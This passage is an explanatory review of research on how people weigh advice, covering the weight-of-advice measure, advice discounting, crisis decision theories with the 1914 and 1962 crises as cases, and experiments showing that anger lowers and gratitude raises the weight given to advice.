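# How emotion, stress and time pressure change the use of advice

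## How the use of advice is measured

Research on advice taking is about people who hear someone else's opinion before making their own decision, such as a manager with a consultant's report or a minister with a briefing. Psychologists and management scholars have found fairly consistently that these people move towards the advice, but that moving further would make them more accurate. There is less research on how this changes when the person deciding is angry, anxious, stressed or short of time. These conditions are common in emergencies, where the advice now sometimes comes from an AI system instead of a colleague.

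Most evidence on how people use advice comes from the laboratory. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020. Of these, 82% used laboratory experiments and 22% used field data, with a few using both. Most of the experiments share one design, and researchers usually summarize the results as a single ratio.

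### The experiment and the formula

In a judge-advisor experiment, a person called the judge makes a judgment, receives advice, and then decides alone on a final judgment. *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (Gino and Schweitzer, 2008) describes a typical example. Participants sat in private cubicles, looked at photographs of three people and estimated how much each person weighed. Later they saw the photographs again, alongside estimates that had supposedly come from another participant, and estimated the weights a second time. The researchers had in fact produced this advice by taking each true weight and adding or subtracting a random number between 2 and 10 pounds. Everyone received the same figures, so differences in the advice could not explain why one group changed its estimates more than another.

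The weight of advice is the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a participant first guesses 150 pounds, learns that the other person guessed 180, and settles on 159. The advice was 30 pounds away and the participant moved 9, so the weight is 9/30, or 0.3. Someone who stays at 150 scores 0, and someone who switches to 180 scores 1.

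Other experimenters ask for the calories in a dish, the year of a historical event or the distance between two cities. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025) explains that numerical answers are convenient because they let researchers measure the use of advice on a continuous scale.

### Why 0.5 is the benchmark

If the judge and the advisor are equally well informed, neither opinion deserves more weight than the other, and the judge should end up halfway between them. The gain from doing so comes from errors cancelling. Suppose each person misses the truth by a random amount with variance σ², that neither leans systematically high or low, and that their errors have nothing to do with each other. A judge who gives the advice weight w then has a final estimate with error variance

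[(1 − w)² + w²] σ²

which is smallest at w = 0.5, where it is half of what either person achieves alone. The typical error (the square root of the variance) falls by about 29%.

| Weight given to advice | Error variance, relative to no advice | Typical error, relative to no advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
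| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same point holds without any statistics. Suppose the person in the photograph weighs 170 pounds. Guesses of 150 and 180 are off by 20 and 10, or 15 on average, while their midpoint of 165 is off by only 5. If the true weight is 140, both guesses are too high, by 10 and 40, and the midpoint is off by 25, the average of the two errors. Averaging therefore never does worse than picking one of the two people at random, and it does better whenever their guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll call bracketing. Their *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006) found that many people wrongly assume an average of two opinions can only be as good as the average person. Fewer people made this mistake when the experimenters made the bracketing easier to notice.

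The 0.5 benchmark applies only when the judge and advisor are equally accurate. If the advisor's typical error is half the judge's, the same algebra puts the best weight on advice at 0.8. Judges rarely know how their errors compare. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* cites a model by Soll and Larrick in which the best strategy depends on how far the two people differ in ability, how likely the judge is to spot who is better, and how much of their information they share. When the judge cannot tell who is better, it is hard to do better than averaging.

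### Advice discounting

Advice discounting means giving advice less weight than one's own opinion when both are equally well informed. Kämmer and colleagues report that people in estimation tasks usually move about a third of the way from their own estimate toward the advice. Across 129 independent samples with 17,296 participants in total, the average weight given to advice was somewhat higher, at 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The true figure may be lower, because the pattern of published results suggests that some studies with low weights were not published.

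Judges give advice more weight when they expect it to be good. The pooled weight is 0.48 when the experimenters present the advice as high in quality, 0.37 when they describe the advisor neutrally and 0.32 when they present the advice as poor. The last two figures do not differ reliably. Age (within adulthood), gender and the individualism of a country's culture do not predict the weight.

Going by the table, a judge who moved 39% of the way every time (a weight of 0.39) would have a typical error only about 2% larger than a judge who averaged perfectly, but few people behave that way. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several advice studies and found that the weights clustered at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a conference talk by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, drew on more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common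 response overall and outright adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies participants refused advice more often than they compromised.

Two judges with the same average weight can benefit differently from advice. A judge who always gives advice a weight of 0.39 would cut error by 28% under the assumptions above. One who ignores advice 61% of the time and adopts it completely the other 39% has the same average but gains nothing, since every final answer is one person's guess. Real judges lie between these extremes. Kämmer and colleagues report that one piece of advice cuts error by about 20% in estimation tasks. Refusals to use advice would account for part of the shortfall from 28%, and so would errors that judge and advisor share.

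People discount advice, but the reasons are less settled. One explanation is the mistaken belief about averaging that Larrick and Soll documented. Another is that judges know the reasons for their own opinion and seldom know the advisor's. Some researchers suppose that judges think they are more objective than the advisor, or that they anchor on their first estimate and adjust it too little. Kämmer and colleagues also review social and emotional motives: people expect to regret a change of mind that turns out badly, dislike losing control of the decision, and fear that relying on others will make them look incompetent. Some discounting is sensible, because advisors may have interests of their own.

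In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes tested two leading explanations for why people discount advice, which are that people have access to their own reasons and that they have an inflated belief in themselves. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, but averaged when combining two other people's estimates, although the feedback about accuracy was identical. Neither explanation adequately accounted for this difference. The result also counts against the view that discounting comes mainly from ignorance of averaging, since people who did not understand averaging should have avoided it in both cases. Something about having already committed to an answer seems to make people discount advice.

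For emotion and stress, the most useful finding is probably that confident judges take less advice, even when their confidence has nothing to do with knowledge. Experimenters have lowered the use of advice by making participants feel powerful, and sleep deprivation has raised it by undermining participants' confidence. Mood could also change the weight judges give to advice by changing how much they trust the advisor.

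### Emotion, stress and haste

Gino and Schweitzer, who reported average weights on advice from 0.17 in angry participants to 0.55 in grateful ones, studied incidental emotion, which is caused by something unrelated to the decision. Integral emotion comes from the decision itself or the people involved in it, as when an official deciding how to answer an ultimatum is angry at the government that sent it. Experimenters like incidental emotion because it should not affect the answer. If a film clip changes how much someone trusts a stranger's guess about a photograph, the clip caused the change and nothing justifies it. Gino and Schweitzer expected integral emotion to have a stronger effect and regarded their design as a conservative test. Their expectation is plausible, but experiments on incidental emotion cannot confirm it. Integral emotion can also reflect relevant information, such as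 good evidence that an opponent is to be feared, so a judge who weighs advice differently because of it is not necessarily making an error.

Anxiety and stress overlap in everyday speech and partly in research. *Worry at Work* (Brooks, 2013) defines state anxiety as distress, bodily arousal or both, in response to a new situation or the prospect of a bad outcome. Anyone can have this temporary state, whereas an anxious personality is a lasting trait. Acute stress is a short-lived bodily and mental response to a demand or threat, which researchers measure by self-report, heart activity or hormones. Because people can worry without a raised pulse, and a hard task can raise the pulse of someone who reports no worry, a result about one state does not carry over to the other without further evidence.

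Time limits and the feeling of being rushed are also distinct. Here, time pressure means a limit on deciding that is shorter than the person would choose to take. An experimenter can set a limit of ten seconds and check that it held, but it puts no pressure on someone who needs only four. Researchers learn how rushed people feel by asking them. People can feel rushed without a deadline, for instance when they believe a rival is about to move first. Studies that impose a deadline may give different answers from studies that induce a sense of hurry. If participants were never asked how rushed they felt, it remains unclear whether the deadline or the feeling was responsible for the result.

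### Using more advice and using it better

A higher weight of advice improves a judgment only if the advice is good enough. Gino and Schweitzer designed their experiment so that the advice was always within 10 pounds of the truth. Participants who moved further towards it therefore generally became more accurate, and anything that made them more receptive would look like an improvement. Gino and Schweitzer note that greater receptivity would do harm if first estimates were accurate and the advice was bad. For example, if the person in the photograph weighs 140 pounds, a judge who starts at 150 becomes less accurate the further they move towards 180.

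Discernment is giving good advice more weight than bad advice. Overreliance is following advice when it is wrong and one's own judgment would have been better. A judge who gives every advisor a weight of 0.4 can have the same average as one who gives good advisors 0.6 and bad ones 0.2, but only the second shows discernment. An emotional state could reduce discernment without changing the average weight. It could also increase the use of advice while making people worse at telling good advice from bad, as Brooks reports of anxious participants. Experimenters can measure discernment only if they vary the quality of the advice, which many studies do not do.

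Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Psychology of advisor choice* includes an experiment that measured how advice changed people's accuracy. Fifty people judged which of two boxes, flashed on a screen for 300 milliseconds, held more dots. The program adjusted the difficulty so that each person was right about 71% of the time without advice. One computer-generated advisor was right 80% of the time and another 60%, and participants received no feedback while they got to know them. Always following the advice would have produced scores of 80% and 60%. Instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with the better advisor and fell by about 1 point with the worse one, a drop too small to distinguish from no change. Participants therefore gained about a third of the possible benefit and avoided most of the possible harm.

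Without feedback, participants probably told the advisors apart by how often each one agreed with them. If a judge is right more often than chance, an accurate advisor who answers independently will agree with the judge more often than an inaccurate one, so agreement is a usable clue to accuracy. But a flatterer can agree just as often without being accurate. Jaquiery cites earlier experiments by Pescetelli and Yeung in which participants, again without feedback, gave more weight to advisors who tended to agree with them than to equally accurate advisors who agreed less. An advisor whose job is to object may therefore have less influence.

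### Where the measure fails

Some problems with this measure are arithmetical. If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Researchers discard such trials, as Jaquiery describes in *General method*, another chapter of the thesis, and so miss an effect of advice, since people tend to become more confident when someone else gives the same number. When the advice is close to the first estimate, small changes produce large weights. A one-pound change gives a weight of 0.5 if the advice was two pounds away, but 0.03 if it was thirty. Because the formula uses absolute values, a participant who reacts against the advice of 180 and moves from 150 down to 141 scores 0.3, the same as one who moves up to 159. Researchers who keep the signs get −0.3 and usually round it up to 0, just as they reduce values above 1 to 1. Rounding up raises the average slightly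 and gives people who react against advice the same score as those who ignore it, which is a drawback in studies of anger.

The measure also works better for numerical estimates than for choices between actions. An official deciding whether to order an evacuation cannot move 30% of the way toward the advice. For such choices, Jaquiery records people's confidence before and after the advice, on a scale from −55 (certain of one answer) to +55 (certain of the other), and counts the shift in the direction of the advice. Someone at 42 who hears a contrary opinion and ends at 2 has shifted 40 points. Agreement could have moved the same person up by only 13, so Jaquiery caps the shift at 13 to keep the two cases comparable. The cap reduces the shift most for people who were nearly certain and then changed their minds, and Jaquiery concedes that these may be the most interesting cases. Kämmer and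 colleagues also find weaker evidence of discounting when people choose between options than when they estimate quantities, so the 0.39 is not the chance that a person will follow a recommendation.

The main difference between these experiments and cautionary advice is that participants start with an estimate rather than a plan. In most of these experiments, the estimate is a guess made minutes earlier about something the participant does not care about, the advisor is anonymous, and the stake is a small bonus. Cautionary advice tells people not to do, or to delay, something they already intend to do. They may have argued for the plan in front of others, spent money on it or risked their reputation. Soll and Mannes's result gives some reason to expect that even a trivial commitment lowers the weight people give to advice, but it cannot be used to estimate how much a serious one would. The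 review by Kämmer and colleagues includes one finding on cautionary advice. Effron and Miller found that people were likely to heed warnings against conduct such as drug use or marital infidelity only if the advisor had done the same thing and suffered for it.

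## Theories of decision-making in crises, 1977 to 1996

Psychologists and political scientists who studied crises began with people who already had a plan, such as a patient who had put off surgery or a government that had drafted an ultimatum. Most judge-advisor experiments begin with an estimate instead. Between 1977 and 1996, the crisis researchers produced three theories of how stress and threat affect people who already have a plan. Only the earliest deals directly with warnings, but all three have implications for cautionary advice, and these implications sometimes conflict.

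### Conflict theory

Irving Janis and Leon Mann based the theory in *Decision Making* (1977) partly on research into how people react to emergency warnings. A warning gives people a reason to change course while their reasons for carrying on remain, and this conflict is stressful. Janis and Mann argue that people cope with it in one of five ways, depending on how they answer four questions. Are the risks serious if I carry on? Are they serious if I change course? Can I realistically hope to find something better? Is there enough time to look for it?

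| Coping pattern | What the person believes | Implied response to a warning against the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Unconflicted adherence | Carrying on is safe | Carries on and pays the warning little attention |
| Unconflicted change | Carrying on is dangerous, but switching is safe | Does what the adviser recommends without examining it |
| Defensive avoidance | Both are dangerous, and there is no hope of anything better | Puts the decision off, leaves it to someone else, or looks for reasons to keep the plan |
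| Hypervigilance | Both are dangerous, and there is no time to find something better | Snatches at whatever promises quick relief, and may then reverse the choice |
| Vigilance | Both are dangerous, but there is hope of something better and time to find it | Weighs the warning on its merits |

The last column applies the theory to advice and does not report experimental results. However, Janis and Mann's definition of vigilance requires a person to take in new information and expert judgment, even when these count against the option that person first preferred.

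Stress is low in unconflicted adherence and unconflicted change, and very high in defensive avoidance and hypervigilance. Janis and Mann therefore expect people to decide best under moderate stress. A calm decision-maker may ignore a warning. The University of Calgary's *Coping Patterns in Decision Making*, a handout for students choosing careers, also associates unconflicted adherence with little anxiety.

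If the theory is right, high stress could lead some people to reject a warning and others to accept it hastily, and an average weight of advice would hide both changes.

A warning can also move someone from one pattern to another. It ends unconflicted adherence if it convinces the person that their current plan is dangerous. But if they see no hope of finding a better plan, the theory predicts defensive avoidance, and they may start finding fault with the warning. An adviser who can point to a safer option, and to the time available for considering it, should have a better chance of being heeded.

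The theory is difficult to test on real crises because researchers can rarely observe what a decision-maker believed at the time. They have to infer the beliefs from the behaviour that the beliefs are supposed to explain. For example, when a general dismisses an intelligence report, researchers can easily claim afterwards that he had given up hope of anything better.

Keinan (1987) tested in the laboratory whether people under stress decide badly because they do not consider all their options. In the experiment, 101 undergraduates (59 women and 42 men) solved decision problems on a computer. Some were threatened with electric shocks that they could control, some with shocks that they could not control, and the rest were not threatened. Both threatened groups were more likely to answer before they had considered every alternative, and they went through the alternatives less systematically.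 Having control over the shocks made no difference to these results.

Certain ways of searching were correlated with solving more problems correctly, but people who are good at such problems may simply search better. A bigger difficulty for conflict theory is that Keinan's participants searched in a hasty, disorganized way even though they had no time limit. Janis and Mann attribute this kind of search to the belief that time is running out. Perhaps the threat made participants feel hurried. If not, stress can cut a search short by itself, and giving frightened decision-makers more time would not be enough to make them consider a warning.

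### Threat and rigidity

In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) apply one argument to individuals, groups and whole organizations. Amabile and Conti (1999) summarize their definition of a threat as an external event or circumstance from which people expect harm to their vital interests. Staw and his co-authors propose that under threat, people take in less information through fewer channels, and control passes to fewer people, higher up the hierarchy. Both effects push the group or organization towards whatever response it has learned best. They base the argument on a review of earlier studies and present no new data.

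Cautionary advice might then never reach the person in charge, because the channel it would have used has closed. If it did arrive, the people who agreed with it might no longer have any say. The thesis still allows some warnings to succeed. If the plan is an improvisation and the adviser recommends the standard drill, rigidity makes the advice more likely to be accepted. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* similarly argues that habitual responses to emergencies are sometimes effective, and that they do most harm when the threat is large, new and unforeseen.

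The claim that leaders gain control under stress has had mixed results in small groups. *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991) cites conflicting earlier studies. Hamblin found in 1958 that groups under stress accepted more of their leader's suggestions, which fits the claim. But Lanzetta found in 1955 that four-person groups under stress asked for opinions more and competed less for leadership. Torrance, who studied military teams, observed that under stress subordinates deferred more to their leaders, and leaders also sought more judgments from others.

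Driskell and Salas tested the two possibilities against each other with 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each student had a partner, seen only on videotape, who was introduced as either Lieutenant Webster, his superior, or Seaman Webster, his inferior. On each of 25 trials, the student chose which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, saw his partner's choice, and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose patterns with no discernible right answer and made the partner disagree on most trials.

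In the stress condition, the researchers told students that a small amount of tear gas would enter the room during the task, and that only their own final score would count for the team. They never released any gas. If stress concentrates authority, students who ranked above their partner should have listened to him less under stress, and students who ranked below him should have listened more, but both groups listened more.

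| Student's rank relative to partner | Switched to partner's answer, no stress | Switched to partner's answer, stress |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 43% | 59% |
| Higher | 27% | 41% |

These percentages are the share of disagreements in which students gave up their own first answer. Rank and stress each had a clear effect (p < .001 for both), and there was no sign that stress affected the two ranks differently (p = .79). Even under stress, senior students yielded slightly less often than junior students who were not under stress.

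This result contradicts the claim about control, at least for pairs of people. Driskell and Salas think the leaders' greater receptivity is generally good and would do harm in very few real situations. The patterns in their experiment had no right answer, so it could not show whether the senior students decided better. It is also unclear why the students became more receptive, since those who expected tear gas also had more responsibility for the score. Driskell and Salas suggest that people under stress may want to check their judgments against someone else's, or to share the blame.

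Driskell and Salas also note that nothing the students did could remove the tear gas, whereas flight crews in an emergency can remove the threat by performing well and may behave differently. They do not think their result rules out centralized control in larger organizations. The student's partner was the only source of information about the task, but a leader with hundreds of subordinates can ignore most of them and rely on a few whom he trusts.

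*The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* reports a later test with 40 teams of three. Members were more likely to name the expert as the most influential person when the expert was competent, and the leader when the expert was incompetent. The teams were likely to choose correctly whoever had the most influence. This is stronger evidence against the thesis than Driskell and Salas's result, because it suggests that teams in a crisis can tell whose advice is worth having. In 2025 there was still no agreement on when the thesis applies. DeBode and Mazzei (2025) reviewed the literature in *Old Habits Die Hard* and asked researchers to clarify which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions.

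Subordinates' deference may be the more serious problem for cautionary advice, because a captain who has become more receptive under stress still cannot benefit from a warning that his first officer does not give. In a 1971 study that Driskell and Salas describe, captains in a flight simulator pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over. In some recorded accidents, crew members had vital information but did not tell the captain.

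Training subordinates to speak up has had limited success by itself. In one study of assertiveness training, lower-status members contributed somewhat more afterwards, but higher-status members considered this improper and reacted with hostility. Driskell and Salas also cite a copilot who repeatedly gave advisories until the captain told him, "Just look out the damn window." They conclude that training must change what both ranks expect of each other.

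### The need for closure

Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, attribute closed-mindedness to the need for closure, a desire for a definite answer to a question, whatever that answer is. This need can arise without threat, and it varies between people and situations. It leads people to seize on early information that promises an answer (urgency), then to freeze on that answer and resist reopening the question (permanence).

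Kruglanski (2004) explains in *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness* that people want closure more when going without it would cause problems, as it would before a deadline, or when noise, fatigue, alcohol or a dull task makes thinking hard work. They want it less when they enjoy the problem, fear a serious mistake, or expect to have to justify their judgment. They may not notice these influences, and whether they stop early or keep looking, they may feel that they have considered about the right amount of information.

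Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, ran the early experiments on time pressure, with 200 high school students and 144 female teacher trainees in Israel. They predicted that people short of time would rely more on the first things they learned about a person, on ethnic stereotypes, and, when estimating a number, on an arbitrary starting figure. They also predicted that people who expected someone to evaluate their judgment would rely on these less.

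The results supported both predictions for first impressions, and so did three further experiments in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* (1985), which also varied the fear of error and the desire for a clear answer in other ways. Kruglanski and Freund also expected time pressure to matter most to people who were worried about being judged, because they would otherwise think carefully. A minister who will have to answer for a decision is in much the same position.

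Fatigue has similar effects. Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996) asked psychology students to play a personnel manager and say which documents they wanted to see before judging a job applicant. Some did the task before or after an ordinary class, and others did it straight after a final examination. The tired students asked for fewer pages, while students whom the researchers held accountable for their judgment asked for more.

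The theory's most important implication for cautionary advice is that the same pressure can have opposite effects at different times. People who want closure should be easier to influence before they have formed a view, because the advice offers them an answer, but harder to influence once they have settled on a plan. Kruglanski, Webster and Klem found both effects in 1993, when they had pairs of students discuss a lawsuit as if they were jurors. For some pairs, they ran a noisy printer in the background to raise the need for closure. The noise made students easier to persuade if they had little basis for an opinion before the discussion, and harder to persuade if they already had one.

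This might explain why the students in Driskell and Salas's experiment became more receptive under stress. They had just made a first choice between two patterns that they could not tell apart, so they had almost nothing to freeze on, whereas a general who has spent a month on an invasion plan has a great deal to freeze on. But the two experiments used different stressors and tasks, and no experiment described here varied both the strength of a prior plan and the kind of stress.

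People who want closure also tend to be more confident, even though they have considered less. Kruglanski reports this under time pressure, in noise and during dull tasks, and suggests that people feel sure of an answer because they never thought of the alternatives. The experiments reviewed by Kämmer and colleagues indicate that confident judges take less advice, so this confidence is another reason for hurried people to discount a warning. The need for closure may have a similar effect in groups. Kruglanski, Pierro and Mannetti link a high need for closure to pressure for uniform opinions, support for autocratic leaders and rejection of dissenting members. Staw's group expects dissenters to be treated in much the same way, but explains it differently.

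Most people with a plan want to hear that it is sound. Kruglanski calls this desire for a particular answer a need for specific closure, and it affects how people treat good and bad news. Ditto and Lopez (1992) gave participants a test for an invented enzyme deficiency. Those whose results indicated the deficiency took longer to accept that the test was finished than those whose results did not. In another experiment, all participants tested positive for the enzyme, and those who believed it was unhealthy thought of more things in their recent lives that might have distorted the test.

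Unwelcome evidence can still convince people if it is strong. In a further experiment, Ditto and colleagues (1998) told participants that unusual blood sugar could produce a false reading, describing this as fairly likely to some and as possible but improbable to others. Participants who received good news rated the test as equally accurate either way. Those who received bad news rated it as inaccurate when a false reading was likely, but as accurate when one was improbable. Participants were therefore more discerning about evidence they disliked. If cautionary advice works the same way, a decision-maker will find fault with a weak warning and accept weak encouragement, but a well-supported warning may still be convincing.

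### The crises of 1914 and 1962

Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce the pressure on a government that expects war within days, so some researchers have studied diplomatic archives instead. Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock (1977) scored leaders' communications for integrative complexity, which is usually rated from 1 to 7. A statement that presents only one side of an issue scores 1. Statements score higher when they recognize several considerations, and higher still when they connect them, for example by explaining that a firm reply might deter an opponent but also leave that opponent no way to back down.

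Suedfeld and Tetlock compared two crises that ended in war (1914 and 1950) with three that did not (1911, 1948 and 1962), and found lower complexity in the crises that led to war. As the crises approached their climax, complexity fell in 1914 and rose in 1962. Suedfeld and Bluck (1988) later found that complexity also fell in the statements of governments that were preparing surprise attacks. A leader who writes in one-sided terms may well be less open to contrary advice, but these studies measured how leaders expressed themselves and did not measure that openness directly.

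The political scientist Ole Holsti compared 1914 and 1962 in more detail in *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972). For 1914 he analysed documents that European leaders wrote between late June and early August. As war approached, the leaders mentioned the shortage of time more often. They also came to believe that they had few choices left, while their opponents could still choose peace. If every government believes this, each will wait for another to give way.

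German leaders had contrary advice. Prince Lichnowsky, their ambassador in London, warned them repeatedly during July that Britain would probably not stay out of a war with France, but they gave his warnings little weight. On 29 July the British foreign secretary told Lichnowsky much the same, and that night the German chancellor began pressing Austria-Hungary to accept a compromise. By then Austria-Hungary had already declared war on Serbia. Meanwhile the chief of the German general staff was urging the Austrians to mobilize against Russia. German policy suffered partly because two authorities were sending an ally opposite advice, which does not look like control passing to a single authority.

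In October 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On the first day he expected to order an air strike against them. He and a small group of advisers then debated in private for six days before he announced a naval blockade instead. During that time some advisers objected that a surprise attack would be wrong and could lead to a wider war, and the general who would have commanded the air strike admitted that it might not destroy every missile. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, later wrote that the group would probably have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

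Holsti's comparison suggests that leaders can limit the effects of stress by deliberately making time and keeping their options open. It also only partly supports the threat-rigidity thesis. Kennedy concentrated the decision in a very small group, as Staw and his co-authors would expect, but that group considered more alternatives as the week went on.

### Why selected cases cannot establish cause

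The historical evidence fits the theories reasonably well, but it cannot show that stress made leaders ignore advice, or that ignoring advice led to war. The crises of 1914 and 1962 differed in many other ways. Five great powers were involved in 1914, some with mobilization plans that depended on moving first. In 1962, two governments made most of the decisions, and both knew a nuclear war could destroy them. Kennedy had also recently read a history of how Europe stumbled into the First World War.

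Suedfeld and Tetlock's comparison also covers only five crises, two of which led to war. If complexity had no connection with war, those two would still have the lowest scores one time in ten. Scoring more documents from each crisis does not solve this problem, because letters written by the same few people in the same month are not independent evidence about crises in general.

The decision to go to war may also cause the drop in complexity, rather than result from it. A government that has decided to attack no longer needs to weigh alternatives, and it has reasons to present its position as simple. Its statements might therefore become less complex even if stress had little effect. This explanation seems especially likely to fit the governments that planned surprise attacks.

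Researchers also tend to study the crises that people remember, which are wars and near-disasters. Stressed leaders may have ignored many warnings without consequence, and other leaders may have listened carefully and still had bad results. Without these cases, researchers cannot say how often ignoring advice leads to disaster. Outcomes are also a poor guide to the quality of a decision. Kennedy did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had tactical nuclear weapons, and the crisis could have ended in war despite his six days of discussion.

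Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) reduced the problem of selection by examining 19 international crises that involved the United States. They coded how well each administration had made its decisions, and outside experts rated the outcomes. Better procedures went with better outcomes. This is stronger evidence than a single pair of cases, but the histories they used came from writers who knew how each crisis had ended and may have been inclined to find fault with the process behind a failure. Easy crises may also allow both careful procedures and good results.

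### Multiple advocacy

In *Presidential Decisionmaking in Foreign Policy* (1980), the political scientist Alexander George proposed a remedy he called multiple advocacy. The American president hears advisers with different views argue for them in front of one another, and then decides. A senior official runs the process without pushing a policy of their own, makes sure that weaker advocates have the staff and information they need, and brings in new advisers if nobody is defending a serious option.

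Alexander George wanted advocates who believed their own arguments. A leader can instead appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group favours, but the others know that objecting is the advocate's job and can listen without taking the objections seriously. Under Secretary of State George Ball sincerely opposed escalation in Vietnam, but President Johnson's colleagues came to treat him in roughly this way in the mid-1960s.

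The proposal addresses each of the three theories. It keeps open several channels of information, which tend to close under threat. It gives the president alternatives before he has frozen on a plan, and some reason to hope that one of them is better. Driskell and Salas's evidence on status suggests that the president would have to invite disagreement openly, since subordinates tend to withhold it and superiors tend to resent it.

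George based his case largely on histories of past decisions, so it has the same weakness as the comparison of 1914 with 1962. He also recognized that multiple advocacy is practical only with advisers of roughly equal influence and competence, a president who takes part, and enough time for debate. Kennedy had six days in 1962. In 1914, Tsar Nicholas II cancelled Russia's general mobilization on the evening of 29 July, after a conciliatory telegram from the German emperor. The next afternoon, his foreign minister persuaded him in about an hour to order it again.

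## Anger and gratitude: the experiments of 2005 to 2008

The crisis theorists mostly studied how much stress a person was under. In the 2000s, experimenters began to ask whether the kind of emotion also matters, since a furious person and a grieving person may be equally upset. Dunn and Schweitzer (2005), in *Feeling and Believing*, tested how several emotions affect trust in other people. Three years later, Schweitzer and Francesca Gino used the results to predict who would take advice.

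### How anger spills over onto other people

For their first experiment, Dunn and Schweitzer recruited 120 people at a train station and gave each a candy bar for taking part. Participants wrote about the event in their lives that had made them angriest, saddest or happiest. They also rated a co-worker or acquaintance on a trust scale from 1 to 7, with questions such as whether this person would repay a $40 loan. Happy participants gave an average rating of 5.78, sad ones 5.06 and angry ones 4.05, although none of the events clearly involved the person they were rating.

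Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, so unpleasantness alone cannot explain the full-point gap between them. Dunn and Schweitzer start from the idea that people often judge something by how they feel about it, and mistake feelings that have other causes for their reaction to it. They cite a 1983 study by Schwarz and Clore, in which people reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, unless the researchers had first drawn their attention to the weather.

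Dunn and Schweitzer add that this mistake is more likely when the feeling seems relevant to the question. Anger and gratitude are usually about what somebody else has done, sadness is about circumstances, and guilt and pride are about oneself. A manager who is still angry at a client may take that anger as information about the next person he has to judge. He is less likely to do this with guilt, because a bad feeling about himself seems to have no bearing on anyone else.

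They tested this on another 161 people at the station. Average trust was 4.47 after writing about anger, 5.07 after guilt, 5.12 after pride and 5.74 after gratitude. Guilt and pride had almost the same effect, although one is unpleasant and the other pleasant, while anger and gratitude differed by 1.27 points. A smaller experiment suggested that participants had to feel the emotion for it to affect trust, since briefly recalling a time they had been angry or grateful, without describing it, made no difference.

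Only the last experiment included a neutral group. When students rated a fellow student they did not know well, trust averaged 4.45 in the anger group, 5.06 in the neutral group and 5.77 in the gratitude group. Emotion had no detectable effect when they rated someone they knew well. Dunn and Schweitzer suggest that people already have an opinion of a close friend and just recall it.

The effect also disappeared when people were reminded where their feelings came from. In a laboratory version, students saw an interview with a young man, then watched either a comedy routine or a scene of teenagers harassing an Amish man. Those who saw the comedy trusted the interviewee more than those who saw the harassment (5.44 versus 4.87). Other students were shown a message for ten seconds after the clip, saying that film clips like these can influence people's emotions. They reported about as much anger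 or happiness as the students who saw no message, but their trust ratings were nearly the same whichever clip they watched (5.39 and 5.33).

A leader's bad mood might therefore do little harm to a long-serving adviser but more to an expert who arrives during the emergency. It is unclear how long the harm would last, because participants gave their ratings soon after the emotional task. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, reported that Dunn and Schweitzer did not know whether such emotions persist for minutes or weeks.

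### The weight of advice after a film clip

Gino and Schweitzer applied the idea to advice. In their first experiment, 109 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University guessed strangers' weights before and after seeing advice. Between the two guesses, they watched a clip of less than four minutes, supposedly for a separate study of imagination. The anger clip showed someone treating a man unfairly, the gratitude clip showed co-workers doing a man an unexpected favour, and the neutral clip showed fish at the Great Barrier Reef. The anger and gratitude groups wrote about how they would feel in the man's place, and the neutral group wrote about their daily activities.

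The clips seem to have produced the intended emotions. On a scale from 0 to 8, the anger group reported anger of 5.5, compared with 1.4 in the neutral group. The gratitude group reported gratitude of 5.5, compared with 2.8 in the neutral group. The researchers asked about these feelings only after participants had made their second guesses, because naming an emotion can weaken its influence.

The second experiment, with 107 people who each received $7, repeated the procedure and added questions about trust. The average weights of advice were almost the same.

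| Group | Experiment 1: mean weight (standard deviation) | Experiment 2: mean weight (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.17 (0.14) | 0.18 (0.14) |
| Neutral | 0.27 (0.19) | 0.26 (0.18) |
| Gratitude | 0.55 (0.29) | 0.52 (0.27) |

If the advice had been 30 pounds away from the first guess, the average angry participant in the first experiment would have moved about 5 pounds towards it, the average neutral one 8 and the average grateful one 16 or 17.

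Gratitude had a much larger effect than anger. Psychologists often measure such differences with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and by convention call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Compared with the neutral state, the effect of gratitude was 1.16 in the first experiment and 1.18 in the second, while that of anger was 0.58 and 0.51. Anger's effect may have been smaller partly because neutral participants already moved only about a quarter of the way toward the advice, which left little room for a decrease.

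The statistical evidence for anger is weaker too. The p-values for anger against the neutral state were .017 and .039, while those for gratitude were below .001. Gino and Schweitzer examined anger again in one of the anxiety experiments they published with Brooks in 2012.

### Trust as the proposed mechanism

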